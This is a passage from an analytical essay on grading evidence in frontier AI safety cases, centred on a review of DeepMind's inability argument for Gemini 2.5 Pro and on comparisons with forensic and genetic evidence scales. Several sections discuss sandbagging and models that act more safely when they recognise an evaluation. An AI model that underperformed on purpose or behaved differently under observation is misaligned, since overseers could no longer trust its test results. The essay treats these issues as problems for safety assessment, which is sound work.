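In nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model has to realise that it can't finish unless it changes a configuration file, which contains settings that control how it runs. One of the other two tasks involves repairing a broken tool, and the other involves finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests rather than eleven.

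DeepMind's description of situational awareness is much broader than this. It has three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts to achieve an objective, and seeking out new information. The suite mainly tests one form of the second part, in one kind of environment (a Linux computer on which the model can reach its own settings) and mostly within a single session. A model that learned about its surroundings gradually, from stored notes or many conversations, would have no opportunity to show it.

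The reviewers also point out that the tasks measure action rather than awareness. A model may recognize that a setting is blocking it and still fail because it gives up too early, uses its tools badly or decides to leave the setting alone.

These are good reasons for grading the claim about deployment as weak, but the moderate grade for the narrow claim seems too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 attempts on each of eight tasks. A model that could do one of these tasks one time in ten would have about a 0.5% chance of failing all 50 attempts. The failures are therefore very strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do these tasks when set up in this way.

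The reviewers argue that the failures are only moderately more likely under the narrow claim than under rival explanations, such as poor tool use. But a model that fails because it uses tools badly still does not reliably show the behaviour, so poor tool use is one way the narrow claim could be true. It is a rival only to a claim about why the model failed. The reviewers seem to have graded a claim somewhere between the two they wrote down, namely that the model lacks the specific skill the tasks were designed to measure. "Moderate" is a fair grade for that claim but too low for the narrow claim as worded.

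### Failed tests as evidence of inability

In both suites, the same evidence gets a lower grade when the claim widens from the tests to deployment. If the model lacks the ability, its failures are just as expected as before, but the counterclaim is now broader. The counterclaim to "the model can't do these tasks" is that it can, and a model that can do them will usually pass. The counterclaim to "the model lacks the ability in deployment" also covers models that have the ability in a form the tests miss, and those models fail too.

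Some invented figures show how large the effect is. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time. A capable model whose ability the tests can detect fails 5% of the time, and a capable model whose ability they miss fails 95% of the time, like a model with no ability at all. The likelihood ratio then depends on how probable it is that the tests would miss the ability, if the model had it:

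| Chance that the tests would miss the ability | P(E\|not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Even a 10% chance of missing the ability cuts the ratio by almost two-thirds. There is also an upper limit. If m is the chance that the tests would miss the ability, and models with a missed ability fail as often as models without it, then P(E|not-C) is at least m × P(E|C), so

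P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) ≤ 1/m

With m at 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 2. Repeating the same tests would not help, because a model whose ability they miss would keep failing them. The developer can raise this limit only by reducing m, for instance by testing the system as people will use it. A model that passes, however, has shown that it can do the task. The reviewers therefore describe failed tests as giving a lower bound on a model's ability.

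Nobody has measured m for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these tests could miss an ability in three main ways.

The model may have the ability but lack something else that the tests require, such as planning or skill with tools. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better than the 2.5 models on machine learning research tasks, but Google reports that it scored much lower on Oversight Pattern. This suggests that the score depends on something besides the ability in question, unless the newer model was worse at this kind of task.

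The deployed system may also be more capable than the model that DeepMind tested. Barrett's team described a typical deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, and argued that the tests cover only the language model at its centre. This is slightly unfair to DeepMind, which ran the tests with scaffolding, software that prompted the model to reason step by step and reflect on its progress. But the scaffolding did not reproduce a whole deployment. Memory that carries over between sessions, or company documents given to the model, could supply knowledge that the model failed to work out in the tests.

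Finally, the model may fail the tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The reviewers object that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but gave no argument to rule it out. Sandbagging is a bigger problem here than in most testing because the abilities being tested make it easier. Situational awareness helps a model notice a test, and stealth helps it hide that it is holding back. DeepMind can't reply that the model would have no motive, because its safety case sets out to show that the model is safe even if it is misaligned.

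When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, it looked for sandbagging by running automated checks and reading some of the transcripts. It found none, though in several transcripts the model identified its environment as artificial. This is modest evidence against sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro, but little evidence either way about the older model.

One of those transcripts shows that a model can do badly because of its awareness, without intending to deceive. In a challenge with a faulty calculator, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that in such environments it is usually best to accept a tool's odd results, in case a later check depends on them. A model that follows this reasoning leaves the tool broken and so fails a test of situational awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which studied what Gemini models tend to do rather than what they can do, found that they sometimes correctly recognise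 a scenario as an evaluation and then typically act more safely. A model that becomes more cautious in this way might leave its own settings alone during a test and change them elsewhere.

The failures still raise the probability that the model lacks the ability, because some capable models would have passed, and "weak confirmation" expresses that well. But Google relies heavily on the inference from poor test results to a missing ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk because "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. One of the levels now covers stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's tendencies and Google's defences as well as the model's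 abilities. For a model that does not reach it, the decision depends mainly on that inference, though Google also allows for expert judgement and other evidence.

### The reviewers and their verdict

Grading was a small part of the review. The team also described the deployed system, traced routes to harm, listed defeaters and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. All six reviewers had strong technical backgrounds, but for some this was their first work on safety cases. The team published one grade per claim and did not report how closely the two people who weighed the evidence agreed, so readers cannot tell whether another pair would have chosen the same grades.

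The team's limited contact with DeepMind probably affected the grades too. Much of the doubt about the wider claims concerns why the model failed, which full transcripts of its attempts would help settle. A transcript might show that the model never considered concealment, or that it had a good plan but then made a mistake with a tool. The reviewers include representative logs among the things developers should give outside reviewers.

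The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which is a recognised way to counter a developer's bias towards its own product. They were not hostile, and they praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses. Still, people looking for faults may choose the lower grade when they are undecided between two. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. That choice should affect how much support the case needs, but not how much support the evidence gives it.

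The two graders valued grading the evidence because it forced them to examine it from different angles. However, they said the outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend the exercise to other reviewers only if time permits.

The reviewers do not explain why the grades were of so little use, but the rest of the review suggests that the argument had too many other problems for the grades to matter much. The reviewers saw on first reading that the safety case was incomplete, then found undefined terms, missing steps and unresolved defeaters. They did not assess confidence in the top claim because the argument was not yet sound. Grades matter most when an argument is otherwise in order and the remaining question is whether the evidence is strong enough. Here, even a grade of "strong" would not have fixed the other problems. The summary of findings lists the weak confirmation from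 the tests as one of nine gaps.

### Reuse in August 2026

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used the grades again four months later in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the original review, so the grades had not been adopted independently. The paper proposes a way to check that people who approve an AI system understand it well enough to do so. The team tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

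RobotCorp needs its own safety case, and the team asked whether DeepMind's could be one component of it, much as a carmaker might rely on a supplier's safety documents for a part. They kept DeepMind's inability argument as one of three lines of support. To show how well the evidence supported that argument, they cited the April review but repeated only its two findings of weak confirmation, both for claims about deployment. Leaving out the two moderate grades was reasonable, because a company that wants to use the agent has little interest in how the agent performs on DeepMind's tasks.

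However, the team did not weigh the evidence again, even though the deployment had changed. DeepMind's case covered severe harm from internal use at Google, under Google's oversight. RobotCorp would give the agent different tools and supervision, and its limit was a loss of $10 million or a single death. The claim that the model lacks the stealth that matters at RobotCorp is new, so it needs its own grade. That grade might well be "weak" again, but the April review can't establish that.

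Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also list the objection that the comparison between the model and people "inverts" on two of the five stealth tasks. This makes the original moderate grade look generous for the claim that the model does worse than people.

The reviewers concluded that the inability argument was too weak to keep. They expect any future version of RobotCorp's case to rely instead on physical limits on the robots and checks of the agent's code. Those parts have no grades yet because nobody has gathered the evidence for them.

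## Where one grade ends and the next begins

Barrett and colleagues do not define the boundaries between their grades. Their appendix on weighing the evidence gives a grade and a reason for each claim, but no likelihood ratio or other test that separates "weak" from "moderate". They come closest to a definition in the discussion of situational awareness, where they call the model's failures "only moderately more expected" under the narrow claim than under rival explanations, and only slightly more expected under the claim about deployment.

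Suppose two assessors study the same test results and both arrive at a likelihood ratio of 6. One is a statician who calls anything from about 3 to 10 "moderate". The other comes from a forensic laboratory where "moderate" starts at 10. They report "moderate" and "weak", and a reader sees a disagreement that doesn't exist. Hiding a real disagreement is worse, because nobody would notice it. If the statistician's ratio were 6 and the forensic assessor's were 60, both would write "moderate", but a claim that started at 50% would be 86% probable according to the first and 98% according to the second. The two people who weighed the DeepMind evidence could have chosen the same grades and still disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

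### What "moderate" and "strong" mean elsewhere

Several other fields have attached numbers to such words. The statistician Harold Jeffreys created one of the oldest scales, which grades Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for claims that don't make one exact prediction. "This coin is fair" gives a definite probability for any run of tosses, but "this coin is biased" doesn't, because the coin could be biased to any degree. The Bayes factor averages the probability of the evidence over the possible degrees of bias, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible beforehand.

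In a standard example, 200 trials produce 115 successes. One claim is that the success rate is exactly 50%, and the other is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The probability of getting 115 successes is about 0.0060 under the first claim and 0.0050 under the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.2 in favour of a 50% rate, which Jeffreys's scale classes as "barely worth mentioning". If the rival claim were instead that the rate is exactly 57.5%, the value that fits the data best, the ratio would be about 0.1, or ten to one against a 50% rate. The grade therefore depends on how the assessor specifies the counterclaim, as well as on the boundaries between grades, and a counterclaim such as "the model has the ability" does not specify a success rate.

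Jeffreys put the boundaries half a power of ten apart, at about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. A widely cited 1995 variant by Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery merges two of his grades into one.

Forensic scientists use much higher numbers. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) included a scale in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, and SWGDAM, a working group of mainly North American DNA specialists, has one in the guidelines it updated in April 2025. The table compares these scales with one from medical genetics, whose numbers come from *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018).

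| Scale | "Moderate" | "Strong" | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 3.2 to 10 ("substantial") | 10 to 32 | above 100 ("decisive") |
| Kass and Raftery | 3.2 to 10 ("substantial") | 10 to 100 | above 100 ("decisive") |
| Genetic variants (Tavtigian and colleagues) | about 4.3 | about 18.7 | about 350 ("very strong") |
| ENFSI | 10 to 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 | above 1,000,000 ("extremely strong") |
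| SWGDAM | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 and above ("very strong") |
| Barrett and colleagues | undefined | undefined | undefined ("strong") |

Jeffreys calls a likelihood ratio of 50 "very strong" evidence, Kass and Raftery call it "strong", ENFSI calls it "moderate", and SWGDAM calls it "limited", its lowest grade of support.

The forensic scales probably run so high because of DNA. SWGDAM's sample report describes results that are 23 billion times more likely if a named person contributed to the sample, and a scale that stopped at 100 would be useless for such evidence. ENFSI also says a laboratory should use the same scale for every kind of evidence, so it would grade a few fragments of glass with the same words it uses for DNA.

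All of these bodies treat the boundaries as chosen rather than discovered. ENFSI offers its ranges as an illustration and lets laboratories vary them. SWGDAM calls verbal scales conventions that arise through consensus. ISO's standard for forensic interpretation, part of *Forensic sciences*, puts its examples of opinion scales in an "informative" annex, which means they are not requirements.

### Where the genetic numbers come from

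The genetic scale began with words alone, like the scale Barrett's team used. In 2015 two American professional bodies, the ACMG for medical genetics and the AMP for molecular pathology, published guidelines for judging whether a DNA variant causes disease. Laboratories grade each item of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, then apply rules about which combinations are enough for a verdict such as "pathogenic" (disease-causing) or "likely pathogenic".

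Tavtigian and colleagues asked what likelihood ratios the words would need for these rules to make sense. The rules often let two items of one grade replace one item of the next grade up. Ratios from independent items multiply, so each grade's ratio should be the square of the one below. The team then looked for values that gave the combinations the right level of certainty, which is above 90% for "likely pathogenic". With a prior of 10%, a value of 350 for "very strong" worked well. Taking repeated square roots then gives 18.7 for "strong", 4.3 for "moderate" and 2.08 for "supporting".

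These numbers were fitted to the committee's rules, not derived from counts of how often each kind of evidence turns up in harmful and harmless variants. Other values also fit the main constraints. If the prior is 25%, "very strong" can be as low as 81, which makes "strong" 9 and "moderate" 3. No values made all 18 rules consistent, and two remained out of line. The fit is still impressive because the committee had not considered Bayes' rule when it wrote the guidelines. *OtoVCE*, a later system that uses a language model to help interpret variants linked to hearing loss, applies the same ratios and describes the framework as the one used across the expert panels of ClinGen, a consortium that curates genetic evidence.

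Safety-case reviewers could do the same. If they first agreed which combinations of graded evidence would justify accepting a claim, they could work out what each grade must be worth. They would still have to check the results against real cases, as Tavtigian's team recommends for genetics.

### Choosing boundaries for AI tests

One way to choose a boundary is by how often it would mislead. SWGDAM cites a result it calls Turing's rule: if the counterclaim is true, the chance of getting a likelihood ratio of x or more in favour of the claim is at most 1/x. To see why, take the average likelihood ratio when the counterclaim is true, which means weighting the ratio for each possible result by that result's probability:

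Σ P(E|not-C) × [ P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) ] = Σ P(E|C) ≤ 1

If more than 1 in every x results had a ratio of at least x, this average would exceed 1. So if "strong" starts at 10, at most a tenth of false claims will receive strong support by bad luck, and if it starts at 1,000, at most a thousandth will. SWGDAM chose its categories partly on such grounds. Misleading support mostly falls in its "limited" range, and SWGDAM does not generally expect any in the "very strong" range. The rule covers only bad luck and assumes that the assessor has the probabilities right, so it doesn't protect a reviewer who forgot that the model might be failing on purpose.

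The boundaries also have to separate the ratios that occur in practice. As the previous section showed, a model's failure on tests of an ability cannot support a claim about deployment with a ratio above 1/m, where m is the chance that the tests would miss the ability if the model had it. "Strong" on ENFSI's scale would require m to be no more than one in a thousand. Even "moderate" would require 10% or less, so almost all such evidence would be "weak". Jeffreys's scale is more useful here because it would spread the same evidence over several grades. Its drawback is that "strong" overstates evidence at the bottom of that grade, where a ratio of 10 raises the probability of a claim from 50% only to 91%.

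The choice of scale also affects how generous the published grades look. By the earlier calculation, 50 failures in 50 attempts at a situational awareness task give a ratio of up to about 200 in favor of the narrow claim that the model does not reliably do the task. That ratio is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale, "moderately strong" on ENFSI's and "moderate" on SWGDAM's. The objection that the reviewers' "moderate" was too low is therefore right on Jeffreys's scale but wrong on SWGDAM's.

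Wherever the boundaries lie, some evidence will fall close to one. ENFSI notes that a ratio of 999 is only trivially different from 1,001, though the two get different words on its scale. It therefore requires the word to follow from the ratio and asks that the report give the ratio's order of magnitude. SWGDAM goes further and says that the word should never be given without the number. Reviewers who prefer not to publish numbers could at least write "weak, close to moderate".

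### Whether written criteria produce agreement

Genetics laboratories have tested whether detailed written criteria make people agree. In *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories*, Amendola and colleagues (2016) tried the new guidelines on 99 variants. All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories chosen at random classified each of the other 90, according to *Taming the genome*, a commentary on the study. The laboratories agreed on only 34% of the variants, no better than when they used their own methods. After discussing their differences and reviewing the criteria in detail, they agreed on 71%. *ClinGen Pathogenicity Calculator* likewise reports of this early work that the guidelines did not increase agreement at first but gave laboratories a framework for resolving their disagreements.

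Four laboratories that compared their entries in a public database started with much higher agreement. According to *Clinical Laboratories Implement the ACMG/AMP Guidelines to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations* (2016), their agreement rose from 88% to 92% after they applied the criteria and shared their internal evidence and reasoning. They did both at once, so the criteria may account for only part of the increase.

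A survey in China, *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, gives a better idea of where the disagreements come from. Every laboratory said it followed the guidelines, but they agreed exactly on only one of seven variants. On three others they differed only between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic", and on the remaining three some laboratories found the variant harmful while others found its significance uncertain. The evidence a laboratory listed failed to support its verdict in only 11 of 335 assessments. Most laboratories had therefore applied the combining rules correctly, so they must have differed mainly over which evidence to count and how strong it was.

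Laboratories also adapt the criteria. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 97% of laboratories said their approach was consistent with the guidelines, but only 36% used the evidence criteria exactly as written.

These studies compared final verdicts, each based on several graded items, so they do not directly measure agreement on a single grade. They still suggest that adding numerical boundaries to the five grades would not be enough to make reviewers agree. The genetic guidelines are far more detailed, with 28 separate criteria, and laboratories using them still often disagreed. Agreement seems to improve more when people who have used the same written criteria then compare their reasoning. Barrett's reviewers recommend something similar, individual assessment followed by group discussion. Boundaries would help such a discussion by showing whether two people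 differ about the evidence or only about which word to use for it.

### Mixed and neutral evidence

The middle grade, "mixed or neutral", covers two different situations. Suppose the sensor from the earlier example, which starts with a 10% chance of being watertight, survives an hour in a tank (a likelihood ratio of 9) but, according to a factory record, failed a seal inspection (a ratio of 1/9). If the two results are independent, they cancel out, and this mixed evidence leaves the probability at 10%. The probability would also have stayed at 10% if the engineer had learned only that the serial number was even, which is neutral evidence.

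John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its amount. The balance is the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and the amount is their sum. Keynes called the amount "weight", but "weight of evidence" now usually means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as it did for Good. On that logarithmic scale, the tank test counts for 0.95 and the factory record for −0.95, so their balance is zero, but their amount, ignoring the signs, is 1.9. For the serial number, both the balance and the amount are zero.

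The amount of evidence matters because it affects how far the probability could move later. The probability would rise to 50% if the factory record turned out to belong to another sensor, and fall to about 1% if the tank had been empty. A mistake about the serial number would not change it. An assessor with neutral evidence should look for something relevant, while one with mixed evidence should find out why two good sources disagree, since one of them is probably wrong.

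Genetics has the same problem. A variant is of "uncertain significance" if it meets none of the criteria or if the criteria for harmful and harmless are "contradictory". The guidelines did not define how evenly matched the two sides must be, and conflicting evidence can be far from neutral. Tavtigian's team calculated that two strong items for harm and one strong item against leave a ratio of 18.7 in favor of harm, which raises a 10% prior to 68%. With one very strong and two moderate items for harm and one supporting-level item against, the probability is 99.7%.

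"Mixed" could likewise mean only that the evidence points both ways, or that it also cancels out. The reviewers seem to have meant the second, because they graded the stealth suite as weak confirmation even though they counted two of its five tasks as evidence against the claim. But "weak confirmation" is then ambiguous too, since a ratio of 2 might come from one weak test or from a strong result partly offset by a contrary one. Reviewers should therefore report conflict between items separately from the grade, and use the middle grade only when the overall balance is near zero.

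In ENFSI's example of conflicting evidence, someone is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes. The examiner finds two fragments that match one pane and none that match the other. The match favours the accusation, but the shortage of glass counts against it. ENFSI says that the examiner must use all of this evidence to assess the original accusation, and that switching to the easier question of where the two fragments came from would be misleading. A safety reviewer makes the same mistake by grading only the measured claim when the evidence for the useful claim conflicts.

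The reviewers also left open how close to 1 a ratio must be to count as neutral. SWGDAM rejects any "inconclusive zone", because weak evidence is still evidence and may favour the accused. Some laboratories had based such zones on the highest ratio they saw when testing people known not to have contributed DNA, but that ratio depends on how many people they test. In one SWGDAM example, it was 0.28 with 1,000 profiles and 34,000 with 100,000 profiles.

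A narrow neutral zone could cover evidence that changes the odds by a factor of less than about 1.3, which Good estimated to be the smallest change in belief that people notice in everyday life. On the invented figures in the previous section, tests that fail to find the ability change the odds that much only if their chance of missing it is below about 76%. A reviewer who thinks the chance is higher should grade the result as neutral.

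### A single grade for disconfirmation

The reviewers called two of the stealth results "weak evidence against" the inability claim, but their scale has no such grade, only a single one for disconfirmation.

The difference between weak and strong disconfirmation can decide a case. If a claim starts at 90%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5 lowers it to 86%, while evidence with a ratio of 1/1,000 lowers it to less than 1%. Both count as "disconfirmation", but only the second would make anyone abandon the claim. A reviewer who finds the word too stark for the weaker evidence may grade it "mixed or neutral" instead, and the summary then no longer shows that the evidence was adverse.

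The single grade of disconfirmation also makes the result depend on which side states the claim. If evidence is nine times more likely when a model lacks an ability than when the model has it, the ratio is 9 for the developer's claim that the ability is absent and 1/9 for a critic's claim that it is present. Reviewers can grade the strength of this evidence when they assess the developer's claim, but can report only that it disconfirms the critic's. Both forensic scales avoid this by inverting ratios below 1 and using the same terms to grade support for the alternative. On ENFSI's scale, evidence with a ratio of 1/50 provides "moderate" support for the alternative.

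Assurance 2.0 treats strong evidence against a claim as a defeater, which the developer must deal with whatever its grade. The developer may accept a defeater as a residual risk if it is small enough, and to judge that, people need to know how strong the contrary evidence is. This is a reason to divide disconfirmation into more than one grade. The argument for a single grade is that strong contrary evidence should be rare, because developers choose evidence they think supports their claims, and that the grade only has to show there is a defeater to deal with.

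The original genetic guidelines were lopsided too. Tavtigian's team notes that they had no "moderate" or "very strong" grade for evidence that a variant is harmless. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* nevertheless describes the scheme as effectively having nine levels, four in each direction and one in between. The guidelines also include a "stand alone" criterion, which classifies a variant as harmless regardless of the other evidence. Tavtigian's team left it out of their model because no ordinary likelihood ratio has that effect.

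A safety scale could use a similar category for refutation. If a model does a task that it was claimed to be unable to do, the claim is false, no matter how many times the model failed before. Weak, moderate and strong disconfirmation would then cover evidence that counts against a claim without refuting it.

### When the evidence is strong enough

Reviewers can grade evidence finely, but they eventually have to decide whether it is enough. In Assurance 2.0, the argument above the evidence works like a logical proof, so people must either accept each premise or not. Clarissa, a prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, therefore lets users mark a step from evidence to claim as "accepted" once they judge that the weight of the evidence exceeds some threshold.

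Bloomfield and Rushby don't say what the threshold should be. They suggest finding it by numerical experiment, that is, by trying out representative probabilities and seeing what follows. A simple experiment starts from how probable the claim needs to be:

required likelihood ratio = target odds / prior odds

| Prior | To reach 90% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 891 |
| 50% | 9 | 99 |
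| 90% | 1 | 11 |

The same target can require a ratio of 11 or 891, depending on the prior. Under the formula, a claim that is already 90% probable needs no evidence if 90% is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want the evidence itself to justify the claim, so they set the threshold on a measure of confirmation rather than on the final probability.

It also helps to vary the estimates behind the ratio. For the sensor, the ratio was 0.90/0.10, or 9. Raising the top figure to 0.99 increases the ratio only to 9.9, but halving the bottom figure doubles it to 18. Finding out how often leaky sensors survive the tank is therefore much more useful than refining the other estimate. When several pieces of evidence depend on one another, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend running such experiments in software that models the dependence, then using the results to draw up simpler rules for everyday judgements.

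They advise against treating the resulting scores as a rigid criterion. Assessors should still consider prior beliefs and counterclaims, and explain their judgement in words. This seems wise, because a fixed pass mark would tempt developers to adjust their estimates until they passed, most easily by comparing the claim with a counterclaim that nobody holds. ENFSI warns of the same trick in criminal cases, where "he has nothing to do with it" may produce a higher ratio than the alternative actually in dispute. Its remedy is to agree the competing claims and assign rough probabilities to the possible findings before the examination. An AI developer could likewise write down, before running its tests, how strongly a pass or a failure would count.

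The threshold should also depend on what is at stake. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a case with a lower threshold and less evidence can still be sound, though it deserves less confidence, and may be good enough for a less critical system. Barrett's reviewers judged the DeepMind deployment highly critical but did not say which grade would have been enough. They list "weak confirmation" among the gaps in the case, so "weak" evidently was not enough. Whether "moderate" would have been depends on what ratio the word stands for.

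## Combining grades and carrying them up an argument

Two tests that each weakly confirm a claim might together confirm it weakly, moderately or strongly, and their individual grades don't determine which. Even neutral items can combine into strong evidence. For example, the sender of a file can check whether it arrived unaltered by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, for both the sent and received copies. Either checksum alone is neutral evidence, but if the two match, the file almost certainly arrived intact.

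Barrett's reviewers had to combine results whenever they graded a whole suite of tests, but they published no rule for doing it. Probability theory has one. For two items of evidence, E1 and E2,

P(E1 and E2|C) / P(E1 and E2|not-C) = [ P(E1|C) / P(E1|not-C) ] × [ P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|not-C and E1) ]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio of E2 for someone who already knows E1. If the items are independent given the claim and also given the counterclaim, knowing E1 makes no difference, and the bracket is E2's own ratio. The items' own likelihood ratios multiply, and their weights of evidence (the logarithms of those ratios) add, only when both conditions hold. If the sensor from the earlier example survives the tank and then an unrelated pressure test, each with a ratio of 9, the combined ratio is 81, and the probability that the sensor is watertight goes from 10% to 90%.

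### Points for genetic evidence

Medical genetics has a rule for combining verbal grades of evidence. The 2015 guidelines listed 18 combinations, which *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* describes as the product of clinical consensus. For instance, according to *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants*, one strong, two moderate and two supporting items made a variant "pathogenic", and the same items without the strong one made it "likely pathogenic".

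In *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), Tavtigian's team turned the grades into points proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so they can be added. A supporting item earns 1 point, a moderate one 2, a strong one 4 and a very strong one 8. Evidence that the variant is harmless earns the same points with a minus sign. The class boundaries below come from *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*. The probabilities follow from a prior of 10% and a ratio of 2.08 per point.

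| Total points | Class | Probability that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | at least 99.4% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 98.8% |
| −1 to 5 | Uncertain | 5% to 81% |
| −6 to −2 | Likely benign | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| −7 or less | Benign | less than 0.1% |

The two combinations above come to 10 and 6 points, so each lands exactly on the lower boundary of its class.

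The professional bodies are now drafting a new, points-based version of the guidelines. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report a trial with 30 variants, each classified about 26 times from the same evidence. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, harmless or uncertain. But curators who added up the points and reached the same classification did not always believe it. The draft classed some variants as "likely benign" because of a single negative point. For three of these, at least 92% of the classifications matched, yet between 23% and 42% of the curators said they disagreed with the result. Their doubts are reasonable, because one negative point only halves the odds that a variant is harmful.

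The addition is also valid only if the items are independent in the sense above. *OtoVCE* states this assumption and notes that the guidelines cap the combined strength of purely computational evidence, which limits the error if those items are correlated. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of variants linked to a heart-rhythm disorder, applies a similar cap to two criteria: a computer's prediction that the variant is harmful, and the variant's location in a part of the protein where harmful variants cluster. The prediction may already take the location into account. If the prediction earned 4 points and the location 2, they would reach "likely pathogenic" by themselves, so the study limits the pair to 4.

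### Tests that fail together

Failed tests of an AI model can share a cause too. Suppose a model without some ability always fails each test. A model that has the ability has a 30% chance of failing every test because of a shared fault, such as a broken tool that all the tests rely on. If there is no such fault, it fails each test independently with a probability of 5%. The claim is that the model lacks the ability, so for one failure

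P(E|not-C) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335

and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.335, or about 3. For three failures

P(E|not-C) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05³ = 0.3001

and the ratio is 3.33. Someone who multiplied the three separate ratios would get 27.

| Failures | Ratio if the tests were independent | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 56,000 | 3.33 |

Further tests cannot push the ratio past 1/0.3, the same limit as the 1/m that applies when tests miss an ability. If the claim starts at 50%, one failure raises it to 75% and three raise it to 77%, but the reviewer who multiplied the three ratios would report 96%. That reviewer would call the evidence "strong" on Jeffreys's scale, when it is barely "substantial".

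The failures in this example are independent given the claim, since a model without the ability always fails. They are dependent only given the counterclaim. After a capable model fails one test, there is a 90% chance that it is affected by the shared fault, in which case it will fail the next test too. A reviewer who considers only how an incapable model would behave will miss this dependence.

Checking for the fault is worth more than running further tests. If inspecting the shared tool cut the chance of a fault from 30% to 3%, the same three failures would have a ratio of 33. Barrett's reviewers roughly corrected for dependence by counting DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tasks as about three distinct tests. Even those three could share a fault, for example if the model handles tools badly in all of them.

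### Evidence that would be surprising

Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second item of evidence adds:

P(C|E1 and E2) / P(C|E1) = P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second item raises the probability of the claim. The right side is largest when the second item would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true.

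In the example with the shared fault, one failure raised the probability of the claim from 50% to 75%. Another failure on a similar test is certain if the model lacks the ability and about 90% probable if it has it. This second failure is therefore 97.5% probable overall, so it can raise the claim's probability only to 77%. If the second test instead uses different tools, with a separate 30% chance of a fault, a failure is only 83% probable overall and raises the claim's probability to 90%.

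Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for diverse evidence. After a program has passed many tests, another pass is no surprise, so they recommend something like static analysis, which examines the code without running it. But methods that look different can still share a source of error. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) works through a case in which engineers derive both the software and the test oracle from one specification, so an error in the specification is likely to make both wrong.

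They model this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of what depends on what, with a table of probabilities for each item. Correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07% of the time, a ratio of only about 3. If the engineers first make sure the specification is testable, the figures become 99.45% and 13.33%, a ratio of about 7.5.

Bloomfield and Rushby's network seems to contain an error. Their table gives a bad oracle a 30% chance of passing incorrect software, but their results fit a chance of about 86%. With 30%, incorrect software would pass about 14% of the time, and the ratio would be about 7 before anyone checked the specification. They say they "plucked" the probabilities "from the air", so the error doesn't undermine their general point. But a wrong entry in a network is hard to spot from the output, and this one more than halved the apparent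 strength of the evidence.

### Support for a claim and for what follows from it

A reviewer who has graded one claim can't assume that the same grade applies to whatever that claim entails. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a card drawn from a pack. Learning that the card is an ace raises the probability that it is the Ace of Hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, a likelihood ratio of 17. If it is the Ace of Hearts, it must be red, but learning that it is an ace leaves the probability that it is red at 50%.

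The entailed claim can even become less probable. Suppose we learn instead that the card is either the Ace of Hearts or black. The probability that it is the Ace of Hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/27, but the probability that it is red drops from 1/2 to 1/27, because the evidence rules out the other 25 red cards.

Unlike support, probability never drops when we move from a claim to something it entails. If we are 95% sure of the claim, we must be at least 95% sure of everything that follows from it.

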